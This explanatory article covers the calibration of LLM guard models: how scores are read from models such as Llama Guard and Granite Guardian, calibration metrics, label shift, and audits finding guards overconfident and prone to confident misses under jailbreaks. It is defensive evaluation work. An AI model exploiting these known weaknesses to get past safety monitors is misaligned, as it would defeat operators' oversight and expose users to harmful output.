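# Miscalibration of guard models under adversarial inputs and responses from diverse language models

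## Guard models, their scores and the meaning of calibration

A guard model is a classifier, usually a fine-tuned language model, that labels a chatbot's inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. Companies use guards because safety training alone does not stop users from finding jailbreaks, which are inputs altered to draw a harmful reply from the chatbot. A guard also gives each label a score between 0 and 1, which operators tend to read as its confidence. The guard is *calibrated* if labels with 90% confidence are correct about 90% of the time, and likewise for other confidence levels.

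A guard model's scores may be poorly calibrated in use, because some people write inputs meant to make it fail, and because the operator's language model may write quite differently from the models behind the guard's training data. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine open guards on twelve benchmarks and found them generally overconfident. The guards were badly miscalibrated under jailbreaks, and their reliability varied with the model whose replies they judged.

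### Where the guard sits

A chat system can call its guard before the user's prompt reaches the response model (the language model that writes the reply), before the reply reaches the user, or at both points. Filtering the input catches problems earlier. Filtering only the output gives the response model a chance to handle a bad prompt well, so the guard blocks a reply only when the reply itself is unsafe. According to the model card for Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, input filtering reduced safety violations more than output filtering did in Meta's internal tests, but also raised the overall refusal rate more.

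In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) treated prompt classification and response classification as separate tasks, which to their knowledge nobody had done before. Prompt classification judges whether the user's input is unsafe, and response classification judges whether the reply is unsafe, given that input. For example, if a user asks how to kill a process in Linux, the guard receives only the question for prompt classification and should label it safe despite the word "kill". For response classification, the guard receives both the question and a reply explaining the command, but labels only the reply.

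The two labels can differ. Inan and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America, perhaps out of idle curiosity, and a chatbot that suggests committing a crime by stealing one from a zoo.

One guard usually checks both prompts and replies. In Llama Guard, only the wording of the instruction changes, depending on whether the guard is judging the user's message or the chatbot's. Developers must still leave the reply out when checking a prompt and include both messages when checking a reply, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*.

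### Reading a score from a guard

Most of these guards are generative, meaning that they answer by writing text. Llama Guard's first token (a word or piece of a word, the unit in which language models read and write) is "safe" or "unsafe", and a list of violated categories follows if the content is unsafe. Before writing a token, the model computes a raw number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The usual recipe, which Liu and colleagues follow, keeps the logits $z$ of the two label tokens, throws away the rest and renormalises the pair with a softmax:

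$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

Suppose the logits are 4.0 for "safe" and 6.2 for "unsafe". Their exponentials are about 54.6 and 492.7, so the unsafe score is 492.7 / 547.3, or 0.90. Only the difference between the logits matters, so logits of 14.0 and 16.2 would give the same score.

Confidence is the probability of whichever label the guard chose. An item with an unsafe score of 0.90 gets the label "unsafe" with confidence 0.90, and an item with an unsafe score of 0.03 gets the label "safe" with confidence 0.97. A very low unsafe score therefore means the guard is confident that the item is safe. If that item is in fact dangerous, the guard has made a confident miss.

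Other ways of computing the score give different numbers. *Tutorial*, a post by LuisVasquezBSC on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, takes the softmax over the whole vocabulary instead of over two tokens. With this method, Llama Guard 3 gives a harmless Linux exchange like the one above an unsafe score of about 0.00004. If the two labels in the worked case together had only 80% of the total probability, this method would lower the score from 0.90 to 0.72. The gap should be much smaller for a guard that has properly learned to begin its output with one of its labels.

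Models in IBM's Granite Guardian family answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a risk is present. In *Granite Guardian*, Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024) add up the probabilities of all spellings of each answer among the twenty most likely tokens. If "Yes" has probability 0.50, "yes" 0.20 and "No" 0.30, the risk score is 0.625 when only "Yes" and "No" are counted and 0.70 when "yes" is included.

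Google's guard also answers "Yes" or "No", and *ShieldGemma* (2024) gives a formula for its score with two adjustable constants:

$$p = \frac{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T} + \alpha}{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T} + e^{LL(\text{No})/T} + 2\alpha}$$

$LL$ is the log-likelihood of the token. A temperature $T$ above 1 flattens the score, and a positive $\alpha$ pulls it towards one half. With $T = 2$ and $\alpha = 0$, the worked case's score of 0.90 falls to 0.75. With $T = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, it falls to 0.83, assuming the probabilities of the two answers sum to 1. Google used $T = 1$ and $\alpha = 0$ in its evaluation, which gives the plain softmax. A guard's confidence therefore depends partly on the model and partly on the code that computes the score from its output.

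Models that reason before they answer don't write their verdict first, so their scores have to be read differently. In *Safety-Flag*, a benchmark of ten moderators and three reference models, Hu (2026) read the label probabilities of one such model after it had finished reasoning. Hu also asked the general-purpose models to state their confidence from 1 to 10. This was the only score available for one commercial model, because its interface hides token probabilities.

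*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) introduces LLaDA-Guard, which computes its score without a verdict token. It estimates how probable the text would be if it were unsafe and how probable it would be if it were safe. The unsafe score is the sigmoid of the difference between the two log-probabilities.

### What calibration means

Write $\hat{y}$ for the guard's label, $y$ for the correct one and $\hat{p}$ for the confidence. The guard is perfectly calibrated if, for every level $p$,

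$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{p} = p) = p$$

Evaluators cannot check calibration directly on a finite test set because few verdicts share exactly the same confidence. They instead sort verdicts into bins (0.8 to 0.9, 0.9 to 1.0 and so on) and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. The points of a calibrated guard lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. A guard that chooses the more probable of two labels always has a confidence of at least 0.5, so the left half of its diagram is empty.

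Expected calibration error (ECE) squeezes the diagram into one number. It is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by how many of the $N$ verdicts fall in each bin $B_m$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N} \left| \text{Acc}(B_m) - \text{Conf}(B_m) \right|$$

For example, a guard model might give 100 verdicts, 80 with confidence 0.95 and 20 with confidence 0.60. If 64 of the 80 are right, their accuracy is 0.80, which is 0.15 below their confidence. If 12 of the 20 are right, their accuracy is 0.60, which matches their confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by its share of the verdicts, so here it is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.12.

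This guard is right 76 times in 100 and its average confidence is 0.88. The difference is 0.12, which equals the ECE only because no bin is underconfident. ECE uses absolute gaps, so an underconfident bin would increase it rather than cancel out an overconfident one. ECE has weaknesses, including its dependence on where the bin boundaries are set, but it is the measure most guard studies report.

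### Errors, ranking and probability scores

The other common measures treat "unsafe" as the positive class.

- The false-negative rate, or miss rate, is the share of unsafe items that the guard labels safe. Recall is one minus this.
- The false-positive rate, or false-alarm rate, is the share of safe items that the guard flags.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of flagged items that really are unsafe.
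- AUROC, often just AUC, is the probability that a random unsafe item scores higher than a random safe one. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.
- AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, also covers all thresholds at once but concentrates on the unsafe class.
- The Brier score is the mean of $(p - y)^2$, with $p$ the unsafe score and $y$ equal to 1 for unsafe items and 0 for safe ones.
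- Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the mean of $-\log$ of the probability that the guard gave to the correct label. An unsafe item scored at 0.95 adds 0.05 to the sum, and one scored at 0.05 adds 3.0, so confident errors dominate.

F1 and the two error rates need a threshold, the score at or above which the guard flags an item. This makes published F1 values hard to compare. On ToxicChat, a benchmark of real user prompts, Google reports an F1 of 0.694 for the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma, while Padhi and colleagues report 0.181 for the same guard. Google chose the threshold that maximised F1; Padhi and colleagues used whichever label the guard wrote. (The threshold may not explain the whole gap, since they also gave the guard only its "Dangerous Content" policy, where Google took the highest score over six kinds of harm.)

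Precision, and therefore F1, also depends on how rare unsafe items are. Meta reports 69% recall and an 11% false-positive rate for Llama Guard 4 on its own English test set. If one reply in a hundred is unsafe and those rates carry over, then out of 10,000 replies the guard would catch 69 of the 100 unsafe ones and flag about 1,089 harmless ones. Roughly one flag in seventeen would be correct.

AUROC and AUPRC measure discrimination, which is how well the scores rank unsafe items above safe ones. A guard can rank items perfectly and still give badly calibrated probabilities. For example, a guard that scores five unsafe prompts at 0.90 and five safe prompts at 0.60 has an AUROC of 1, because every unsafe prompt outranks every safe one. At the usual threshold of 0.5, however, it flags all ten. The five safe prompts then have a confidence of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0, and the five unsafe ones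 have a confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 1, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.35. Raising the threshold to 0.75 makes every label correct without changing the scores.

A guard can also be perfectly calibrated and still detect no unsafe content. If 30% of traffic is unsafe and a guard gives every item a score of 0.30, it labels everything safe with confidence 0.70 and is right 70% of the time, so its ECE is zero.

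### What operators do with the number

Thresholds come first. If letting an unsafe item through costs $c_{\text{miss}}$ and blocking a safe one costs $c_{\text{block}}$, then blocking is the cheaper choice whenever

$$p > \frac{c_{\text{block}}}{c_{\text{block}} + c_{\text{miss}}}$$

An operator who thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm should therefore block at 0.1. This rule works only if $p$ is a real probability. Many operators will instead choose an acceptable false-positive rate and find the matching threshold on a labelled sample. Padhi and colleagues evaluate guards in a similar way, and their 8-billion-parameter model catches 68% of harmful items at a false-positive rate of about 0.1. This procedure works without calibration if the guard ranks items well and live traffic resembles the sample. Attackers or a change of response model can make live traffic differ from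 the sample.

Some guard models output only a label, without a probability. Google's team criticized this because it rules out custom thresholds, and gave WildGuard as an example. If a model's weights are open, however, researchers can read probabilities from its logits, as Liu and colleagues did with WildGuard.

Operators also use confidence to choose which verdicts people review. Hu asks whether the error rate on the remaining automated verdicts falls once humans take the least confident ones. In the 100-verdict example, an operator who sends everything below 0.90 to reviewers hands over twenty verdicts, eight of them wrong. The eighty that stay automated have an average confidence of 0.95, so the operator expects four errors among them, but sixteen are wrong. Review has lowered the error rate on automated verdicts only from 24% to 20%, and the operator can't tell this from the scores.

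Developers use confidence in a similar way when they build guards. For one round of human labelling, Padhi and colleagues picked 1,000 examples on which an early version of Granite Guardian was close to undecided. This selection excluded any item that the early version got wrong with high confidence. Google's team kept 10% of its high-confidence examples for this reason.

Finally, researchers use guards for measurement. Lek and colleagues list scoring red-teaming attacks (deliberate attempts to break a model's safeguards) and measuring refusals among the uses of guards. If the guard in such a study confidently labels harmful replies safe, the researchers will count successful attacks as failures and overstate how well a defence works.

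### The main guard families

| Family | Maker | Paper or release | Built on | Sizes and later versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Meta | December 2023 | Llama 2 | 7B; version 4 (12B) in April 2025 |
| Aegis-Guard | NVIDIA | April 2024 | Llama Guard | 7B, in two variants |
| WildGuard | Allen Institute for AI | June 2024 | Mistral 7B | 7B |
| ShieldGemma | Google | July 2024 | Gemma 2 | 2B, 9B, 27B; ShieldGemma 2 in April 2025 |
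| Granite Guardian | IBM | December 2024 | Granite 3.0 | 2B, 8B; version 4.1 (8B) in April 2026 |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | September 2025 | Qwen3 | 0.6B, 4B, 8B |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | October 2025 | gpt-oss | 20B, 120B |

B stands for billions of parameters. Meta made Llama Guard 4 by cutting down a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, and it accepts both images and text. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) supplements the text guards with image moderation. *ExpGuard* (2026), a study of moderation in specialised fields, notes that WildGuard has a third task besides the usual two, which is to detect whether the response model refused. NVIDIA has since released another guard, *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3*, which covers 23 safety categories and nine languages.

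A newer version of a guard model is not always a better safety classifier. On benchmarks unlike its training data, Granite Guardian 4.1 has an F1 of 0.79, compared with 0.81 for version 3.3, according to IBM Research (2026). Version 4.1 improves on other tasks, such as checking whether a text meets a list of instructions.

The HarmBench classifiers and MD-Judge also recur in calibration studies. In their slides, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) credit the HarmBench classifiers to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the Center for AI Safety, and MD-Judge to Shanghai AI Lab. Liu and colleagues tested both on responses only.

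Some families do not fit the two-label scheme. NVIDIA's training data for Aegis-Guard has a "needs caution" category for ambiguous items, which the Defensive variant counts as unsafe and the Permissive variant as safe. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", which anyone computing a single unsafe score must first count as safe or unsafe. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the operator supplies a written policy at run time and the model reasons about it before giving a verdict, so there is no first-token probability to read.

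## What calibration measures can and cannot show

A guard's ECE depends on the test set as well as on the guard. If the share of unsafe items changes, ECE can rise even though the guard gives every item the same score as before. A small test set produces a positive ECE even for a perfectly calibrated guard. ECE can also be near zero when the guard labels most attacks safe with high confidence.

### What research on earlier classifiers found

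Most of the theory comes from work on image classifiers that predates guard models. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that neural networks of the time were overconfident, although researchers in 2005 had found simpler networks well calibrated. Expected calibration error (ECE) was typically between 4% and 10%. On small images in 100 classes, a modern 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for an older five-layer network that made more mistakes.

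Their explanation is that once a network labels nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower the training loss (negative log-likelihood) further only by becoming more confident. In one training run, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on those images rose. Developers usually fine-tune guards with the same kind of loss, so guards may become overconfident too.

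Guo and colleagues assumed that test data resembled the data used for calibration. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, dropped this assumption. They distorted images in 16 ways at five strengths, and also tested text and advertising data. Accuracy and calibration both worsened as the data shifted further from the training data, whichever method they used. Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant chosen on held-out data, gave a low ECE on clean images but not on heavily distorted ones. On the shifted advertising data, it gave a worse Brier score than no correction.

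Later work has complicated the results of those two papers. The image models in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) were better calibrated than their predecessors, and their calibration worsened less under distribution shift. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that even newer models were underconfident on ordinary images. One of these, ConvNeXt, was more accurate than an older Vision Transformer (86.2% versus 81.8%) but had a higher ECE (9.4% versus 3.8%).

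For these newer models, ECE often fell as the images got worse. Distortion raises confidence relative to accuracy, which at first offsets an underconfident model's existing error. Because a lower ECE under shift can come from this offset, evaluators should also report whether confidence is above or below accuracy.

The warning about corrections has held up better. At the strongest distortion, one of Hekler and colleagues' models had an ECE 3.4 points higher with temperature scaling than without it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for geospatial images, reports an ECE under cloud of 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after.

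Good calibration on ordinary data is therefore weak evidence of good calibration elsewhere, though none of this proves that a particular guard is overconfident. Attacks may well be harder for a guard to handle than blur or cloud, because attackers look for inputs that the guard gets wrong.

### When the share of unsafe items changes

The effect of label shift, also called prior shift, on calibration can be calculated exactly. In label shift, the proportions of safe and unsafe items change, but the items in each class look the same as before. For example, an operator might move a guard calibrated on traffic in which 10% of items are unsafe to traffic in which 50% are.

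The guard was calibrated on the old traffic, so of 1,000 items it scored at 0.20, 200 were unsafe and 800 were safe. In the same volume of new traffic, unsafe items are five times as common (50% instead of 10%) and safe items are five-ninths as common (50% instead of 90%). The guard therefore scores 1,000 unsafe items and about 444 safe ones at 0.20. The correct score for these items is now 1,000 / 1,444, or about 0.69.

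Bayes' theorem gives the general rule. Write $\pi$ for the share of unsafe items (the base rate) and $s$ for the guard's score. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{unsafe} \mid s)}{P(\text{safe} \mid s)} = \frac{P(s \mid \text{unsafe})}{P(s \mid \text{safe})} \cdot \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Under label shift, the first factor on the right stays the same. Dividing the equation for the new traffic by the one for the old removes that factor and leaves a correction from the old probability $p$ to the new one $p'$:

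$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

A score of 0.20 has odds of 0.25. The base-rate odds rise from 1/9 to 1, a factor of 9, so the new odds are 2.25 and the new probability is 2.25 / 3.25, or 0.69 again. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) derives the equivalent formula for any number of classes.

A change in the share of unsafe items can have a large effect on ECE. For example, a guard might give only two scores. In 1,000 items with 100 unsafe ones, it scores 100 items at 0.80, of which 80 are unsafe, and 900 items at 0.022, of which 20 are unsafe. Its ECE is zero. If half the items are unsafe instead and the guard's error rates stay the same, its "unsafe" labels are right 97% of the time at a confidence of 80%, and its "safe" labels are right 83% of the time at a confidence of 98%. The ECE rises to about 0.16, because the guard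 is now underconfident when it flags an item and overconfident when it passes one.

The same thing happens in reverse when a guard moves from a balanced benchmark to ordinary traffic. If 1% of items in that traffic are unsafe, a score of 0.90 that was correct on the benchmark should fall to about 0.08.

A guard cannot be calibrated at two different base rates unless all its scores are 0 or 1, because correcting for the base rate changes every score in between. The prompt benchmarks that Liu and colleagues used range from 13% unsafe (ToxicChat) to 100%. Some of the variation in a guard's ECE between those benchmarks must therefore come from their different shares of unsafe prompts, although the prompts differ in other ways too.

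In *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021), such a correction brought a simple classifier's reliability curve almost exactly onto the diagonal. It worked nearly as well with estimated class proportions as with the true ones. Operators rarely know the true share of attacks in live traffic, so they would have to estimate it. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) proposes one way to do this, but notes that classifiers' scores are often overconfident and need calibrating first.

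The correction also carries over existing errors. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that it leaves their size in log-odds unchanged but can enlarge them in probability. If a guard gives 0.02 where 0.04 would be right, correcting from a 10% to a 50% base rate changes these probabilities to about 0.16 and 0.27, and the error grows from 2 percentage points to about 12.

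The formula fails if attackers change what unsafe items look like, because the factor that cancelled then differs between the two kinds of traffic. If a guard was calibrated on ordinary prompts, an evaluator testing it on attacks can first correct its scores for the new base rate. Any miscalibration that remains, beyond sampling noise, comes from a change in the items themselves.

### How many items a test needs

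Sampling noise can make ECE positive even for a perfectly calibrated guard, because ECE adds up absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy, which cannot cancel. Suppose such a guard gives 33 verdicts, all with confidence 0.9. Its measured accuracy would equal 0.9 only if 29.7 verdicts were correct, which is impossible, so its ECE must be above zero.

The size of this bias is easy to estimate. If the true accuracy in a bin of $n$ items is $p$, the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The average absolute deviation of a roughly normal quantity is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8, times its standard deviation (here $\pi$ is the usual constant). For a calibrated guard, then,

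$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ECE}] \approx 0.8 \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N} \sqrt{\frac{p_m(1-p_m)}{n_m}}$$

With all 33 verdicts in one bin at 0.9, this gives an expected ECE of 0.8 × 0.052, or about 4 percentage points. If the confidences instead spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, they fall into eight of the usual 15 bins, with about four verdicts in each, and the expected ECE is around 15 points. If the evaluator bins unsafe scores rather than confidences, and the scores spread over all 15 bins, the expected ECE is around 20 points.

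The number 33 is the size of the smallest group of replies in Liu and colleagues' comparison of response models. The largest group has 69. Two of their other response benchmarks have 2,000 items each, and at that size the bias would be only about 0.5 points in the one-bin case and 2 points in the eight-bin case.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the bias by simulation. They generated verdicts from classifiers whose true calibration they had set themselves, then compared the measured error with the true one. The standard 15-bin ECE was most biased for perfectly calibrated models. With fewer than 500 items, they could reliably detect miscalibration only if it exceeded 10%, and detecting a miscalibration of 2% took more than 10,000 items. (They used a version of ECE that squares the gaps.)

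The bias also affects comparisons. Roelofs and colleagues used standard ECE to pick the best of three correction methods for each of ten models. This led to the right choice for three models, while a less biased measure they developed led to the right choice for seven.

Liu and colleagues found that several guards gave most of their verdicts a confidence above 90%, so equal-width bins put nearly all the verdicts into the top one or two bins and leave the others almost empty. Part of the remedy is to use bins that hold equal numbers of verdicts. Using many bins makes the estimate noisier, but with few bins an overconfident group and an underconfident group can share a bin and cancel out. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) derives upper bounds on the estimate's bias and finds the number of bins that minimises those bounds.

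*V-ECE* (2026) instead fits a correction to the scores on one part of the data and measures how much the correction helps on another part. A badly fitted correction can then only lower the estimate of calibration error, so noise no longer inflates it.

The bias is also smaller for a more accurate guard, because $p(1-p)$ shrinks as $p$ rises from 0.5 to 1. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* proves a similar result for squared ECE. On a small test set, the less accurate of two guards will therefore tend to look worse calibrated even if both are perfectly calibrated.

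Evaluators can check whether chance could explain a guard's expected calibration error (ECE) with a simulation like that of Roelofs and colleagues. They keep the guard's confidences and randomly label each prediction right or wrong, using its confidence as the probability that it is right. They then compute ECE, and repeat the process many times. If the guard's real ECE falls within the usual range of the simulated values, the test gives no good evidence of miscalibration.

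### Test sets with only unsafe items

Two of the seven prompt benchmarks in Liu and colleagues' study contain no safe prompts: SimpleSafetyTests, with 100 prompts, and HarmBench, with 239. On such sets, overconfidence can add no more to ECE than the guard's miss rate. The proof takes two lines. Confidence is at most 1, so in every bin

$$\text{Conf}(B_m) - \text{Acc}(B_m) \le 1 - \text{Acc}(B_m)$$

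The right-hand side is the bin's error rate, and the weighted average of these rates over all bins is the overall error rate.

When every item in a test set is unsafe, a guard's only possible errors are misses, so a guard that misses 5% of the prompts can get at most five points of expected calibration error (ECE) from overconfidence. Any ECE above that comes from underconfidence. A guard that flagged every input with complete certainty would have an ECE of zero on such a test set, but it would be useless in practice because it would also flag every safe input.

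ECE can also be zero when a guard misses unsafe prompts with high confidence. Suppose a guard flags 90 of 100 unsafe prompts and labels the other ten safe, all with confidence 0.90. All 100 verdicts fall in the same bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.90, so ECE is zero and the guard counts as perfectly calibrated on this test.

### Rare attacks among ordinary traffic

Most inputs in live traffic are harmless, which hides misses in another way. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) studied detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a language model will read. Biswas calls the ECE over attacks and harmless inputs together the pooled error. It differs slightly from the ECE used so far because it groups items into bins by their unsafe scores, then compares the average score in each bin with the share of items that are attacks.

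Biswas's proposition is that $m$ confidently missed attacks among $N$ inputs add at most $m/N$ to the pooled error. To prove it, imagine relabelling the missed attacks as harmless while leaving all the scores alone. If a bin has $n_b$ items and $k_b$ of them are missed attacks, relabelling changes the share of attacks in that bin by $k_b/n_b$. The gap between score and share therefore changes by at most $k_b/n_b$. The bin has weight $n_b/N$, so its effect on the pooled error is at most

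$$\frac{n_b}{N} \cdot \frac{k_b}{n_b} = \frac{k_b}{N}$$

and adding up the bins gives $m/N$.

For example, suppose 25 of 10,000 inputs are attacks and the guard scores 20 of those at 0.01. It has misclassified 80% of the attacks as harmless with near-certain confidence, but these misses add at most 0.002 to the pooled error. In Biswas's data, one detector had a pooled error of 0.062 on a set with 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents. By the same argument, the attacks could have added at most 60/838, or about 0.072, however badly the detector scored them.

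The pooled error is at least partly right. If the guard in the example also scores every harmless input at 0.01, then about 0.2% of the inputs with that score are attacks, so the score is, if anything, too high. The guard fails at discrimination, because it gives these attacks the same score as harmless text. An operator who sees a low score can't tell whether the guard has recognised the input as harmless or whether the score is low just because attacks are rare.

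Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, reached a related result independently. They argue that ECE treats a five-point gap the same at every level of confidence, although its consequences differ. At a confidence of 0.55, the gap means an error rate of 50% instead of 45%. At 0.95, it means 10% instead of 5%, so errors are twice as common as the operator expects. They propose the calibrated size ratio (CSR), which weights each error by how improbable the guard's confidence made it:

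$$\text{CSR} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i\,:\,\text{wrong}} \frac{1}{1 - \text{confidence}_i}$$

The ratio has an expected value of 1 for a calibrated classifier, and higher values indicate overconfidence. It can be proved that on any test set with at least one error, some choice of confidences keeps ECE below $1/N$ while making the ratio arbitrarily large. Suppose a guard is right 99 times in 100 and always has confidence 0.999. Its ECE is 0.009, just under 1/100, but its ratio is 10, because it makes one error in 100 verdicts and a calibrated guard with the same confidence would be expected to make one in 1,000. At a confidence of 0.999999, ECE is still below 0.01, but the ratio is 10,000.

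The ratio is so sensitive that one mislabelled test item can dominate it. It cannot be computed if any confidence is exactly 1, and it does not distinguish a confident miss from a confident false alarm.

The other probability scores help only partly. Ovadia and colleagues note that the Brier score and negative log-likelihood, unlike ECE, are proper scoring rules, meaning that a classifier gets the best expected score by giving the true probabilities. But each item adds at most $1/N$ to the Brier score, so $m$ misses again add at most $m/N$. Negative log-likelihood has no such limit, and a miss scored at 0.001 adds $6.9/N$. It is still an average over all traffic, though, so rare misses affect it less as harmless inputs accumulate.

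### Measures computed on attacks alone

Biswas's solution is to leave the harmless inputs out. Severity is the average confidence in "safe" over the attacks that the guard missed. If $p_i$ is the unsafe score of item $i$, $t$ the threshold and $M$ the set of attacks with $p_i < t$, then

$$S = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{i \in M} (1 - p_i)$$

Attack-conditional calibration error is the calibration error over all attacks, caught or missed. Every one of them is truly unsafe, so the correct value in each bin is 1. With $N^+$ attacks in total and $\bar{p}_b$ the average score in bin $b$,

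$$\text{ECE}_{\text{atk}} = \sum_b \frac{|B_b|}{N^+} \left(1 - \bar{p}_b\right) = 1 - \bar{p}_{\text{attacks}}$$

On a test set containing only attacks, expected calibration error (ECE) equals one minus the average score. No score exceeds 1, so the gaps in all bins have the same sign and the choice of bins doesn't affect the result. This also avoids the upward bias that absolute gaps cause in ordinary ECE when samples are small.

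In the earlier example of 100 unsafe prompts, the guard gave an unsafe score of 0.90 to the 90 it caught and 0.10 to the ten it missed. Ordinary ECE was zero, but severity is 0.90 and attack-conditional error is 0.18. Adding a million harmless prompts would not change severity or attack-conditional error, but a different mix of attacks could change both.

A missed attack scores below $t$, so severity is always above $1 - t$. At a threshold of 0.5, severity can be anywhere from 0.5 to 1, so a value of 0.99 is informative. At a threshold of 0.004, the lowest that Biswas used, it must exceed 0.996 even if every missed attack scored just below the threshold. Biswas acknowledges this and reports the threshold beside each value. Severity also doesn't measure how many attacks the guard missed, so one confident miss in a thousand attacks gives the same value as a thousand equally confident misses.

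Attack-conditional error does not test calibration in the sense of the previous section. The two-score guard above was perfectly calibrated at a 10% base rate. It scored 80 unsafe items at 0.80 and the other 20 at 0.022, so its attack-conditional error is 0.36. The error is zero only if every attack gets a score of 1, which a guard can achieve by giving every input a score of 1. An evaluator who reports this error therefore also needs to report the false-positive rate.

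## Benchmark audits on ordinary and adversarial prompts

Most evidence on guard calibration comes from running guards on labelled test sets. Later studies still use the audit that Liu and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025 as a point of comparison. Its best-known result is that guards are much worse calibrated under jailbreaks. The published numbers support a more complicated reading, because at least one guard has low confidence when it correctly flags attacks.

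### Nine guards on public benchmarks

Liu and colleagues used twelve datasets: seven of prompts, four of replies, and one of jailbreak prompts with the resulting replies. They reduced every label to safe or unsafe because guards and benchmarks use different harm categories. They computed ECE with 15 equal-width bins. Six of the nine guards classified both prompts and replies, and the other three classified only replies. They excluded ShieldGemma, which checks one policy at a time, and commercial moderation services, whose scores may not be probabilities.

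WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on replies, at 11.4%. Liu and colleagues describe an ECE above 10% as poor calibration in their slides, so even these two averages count as poor. ECE was below 10% for 11 of the 78 combinations of guard and dataset, and five of those 11 were on the two prompt sets that contain no safe prompts.

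Those two sets also affect the ranking of the guards. The last column below leaves them out and averages the other five.

| Guard | Lowest ECE (%) | Highest ECE (%) | Average, seven prompt sets | Average, five mixed sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 9.0 (OpenAI Moderation) | 68.1 (HarmBench) | 28.5 | 19.7 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 12.2 (XSTest) | 34.7 (Aegis) | 22.9 | 20.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 7.6 (SimpleSafetyTests) | 33.4 (Aegis) | 16.1 | 19.2 |
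| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 8.0 (WildGuardMix) | 50.5 (HarmBench) | 22.7 | 19.7 |
| Aegis-Guard Permissive | 8.2 (ToxicChat) | 59.4 (HarmBench) | 22.0 | 15.5 |
| WildGuard | 4.4 (SimpleSafetyTests) | 33.8 (OpenAI Moderation) | 14.4 | 18.1 |

On average across the mixed sets, Aegis-Guard Permissive is the best calibrated guard and WildGuard is second, but only about five points separate the six guards. Calibration varies far more across datasets than across guards. For example, Llama Guard is the best calibrated of the six on OpenAI Moderation and WildGuard is the worst, while on HarmBench their positions are reversed. An operator would therefore need to know which benchmark its own traffic resembles, as well as the averages, to choose a guard.

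Some of the spread may come from disagreement about what counts as unsafe. HarmBench treats requests for copyrighted text and for misinformation as unsafe. NVIDIA's thirteen safety categories include neither, apart from a catch-all "Other". This difference may be part of why both Aegis-Guards had an ECE above 50% on HarmBench.

The audit found Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard overconfident on WildGuardMix prompts. Its appendix names the two Aegis-Guards and MD-Judge as exceptions to the general pattern. Even so, Aegis-Guard Defensive was poorly calibrated on replies, with an average ECE of 26.1%, the second highest of the nine guard models.

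Liu and colleagues also report error types for the three Llama Guards, which usually erred by missing unsafe content. Llama Guard labelled 60.9% of the unsafe WildGuardMix prompts safe and flagged only 2.4% of the safe ones. But on HarmBench replies, Llama Guard 3 missed 3.7% of the unsafe ones and flagged 35.3% of the safe ones.

### Prompts altered by jailbreaks

The twelfth dataset, Harmbench-adv, has 602 items. Each pairs a prompt that some attack method produced with a language model's reply to it. HarmBench's developers used the set to validate a classifier of their own, and Liu and colleagues used it to test guards on both tasks. For the six guards that do both, mean ECE was 50.8% on the prompts and about 20.5% on the replies. (The paper prints a prompt average of 54.0%, which is the mean of the other five guards without WildGuard.)

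The paper concludes that guards under attack are more reliable on replies than on prompts, and conjectures that jailbreaks differ more from ordinary prompts than the replies to them differ from ordinary replies. But the two numbers are hard to compare because the prompts are probably all unsafe, while the replies are mixed. Each prompt is an attempt to draw out harmful content, though the paper gives no count of safe and unsafe prompts for this set. A companion set with nearly the same replies has 326 safe ones and 270 unsafe ones.

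ECE depends heavily on the mix of safe and unsafe items. The two-score guard from the previous section was perfectly calibrated at a 10% base rate, but its ECE would be 36% on unsafe items alone. The same effect could explain a large part of the gap between 50.8% and 20.5%.

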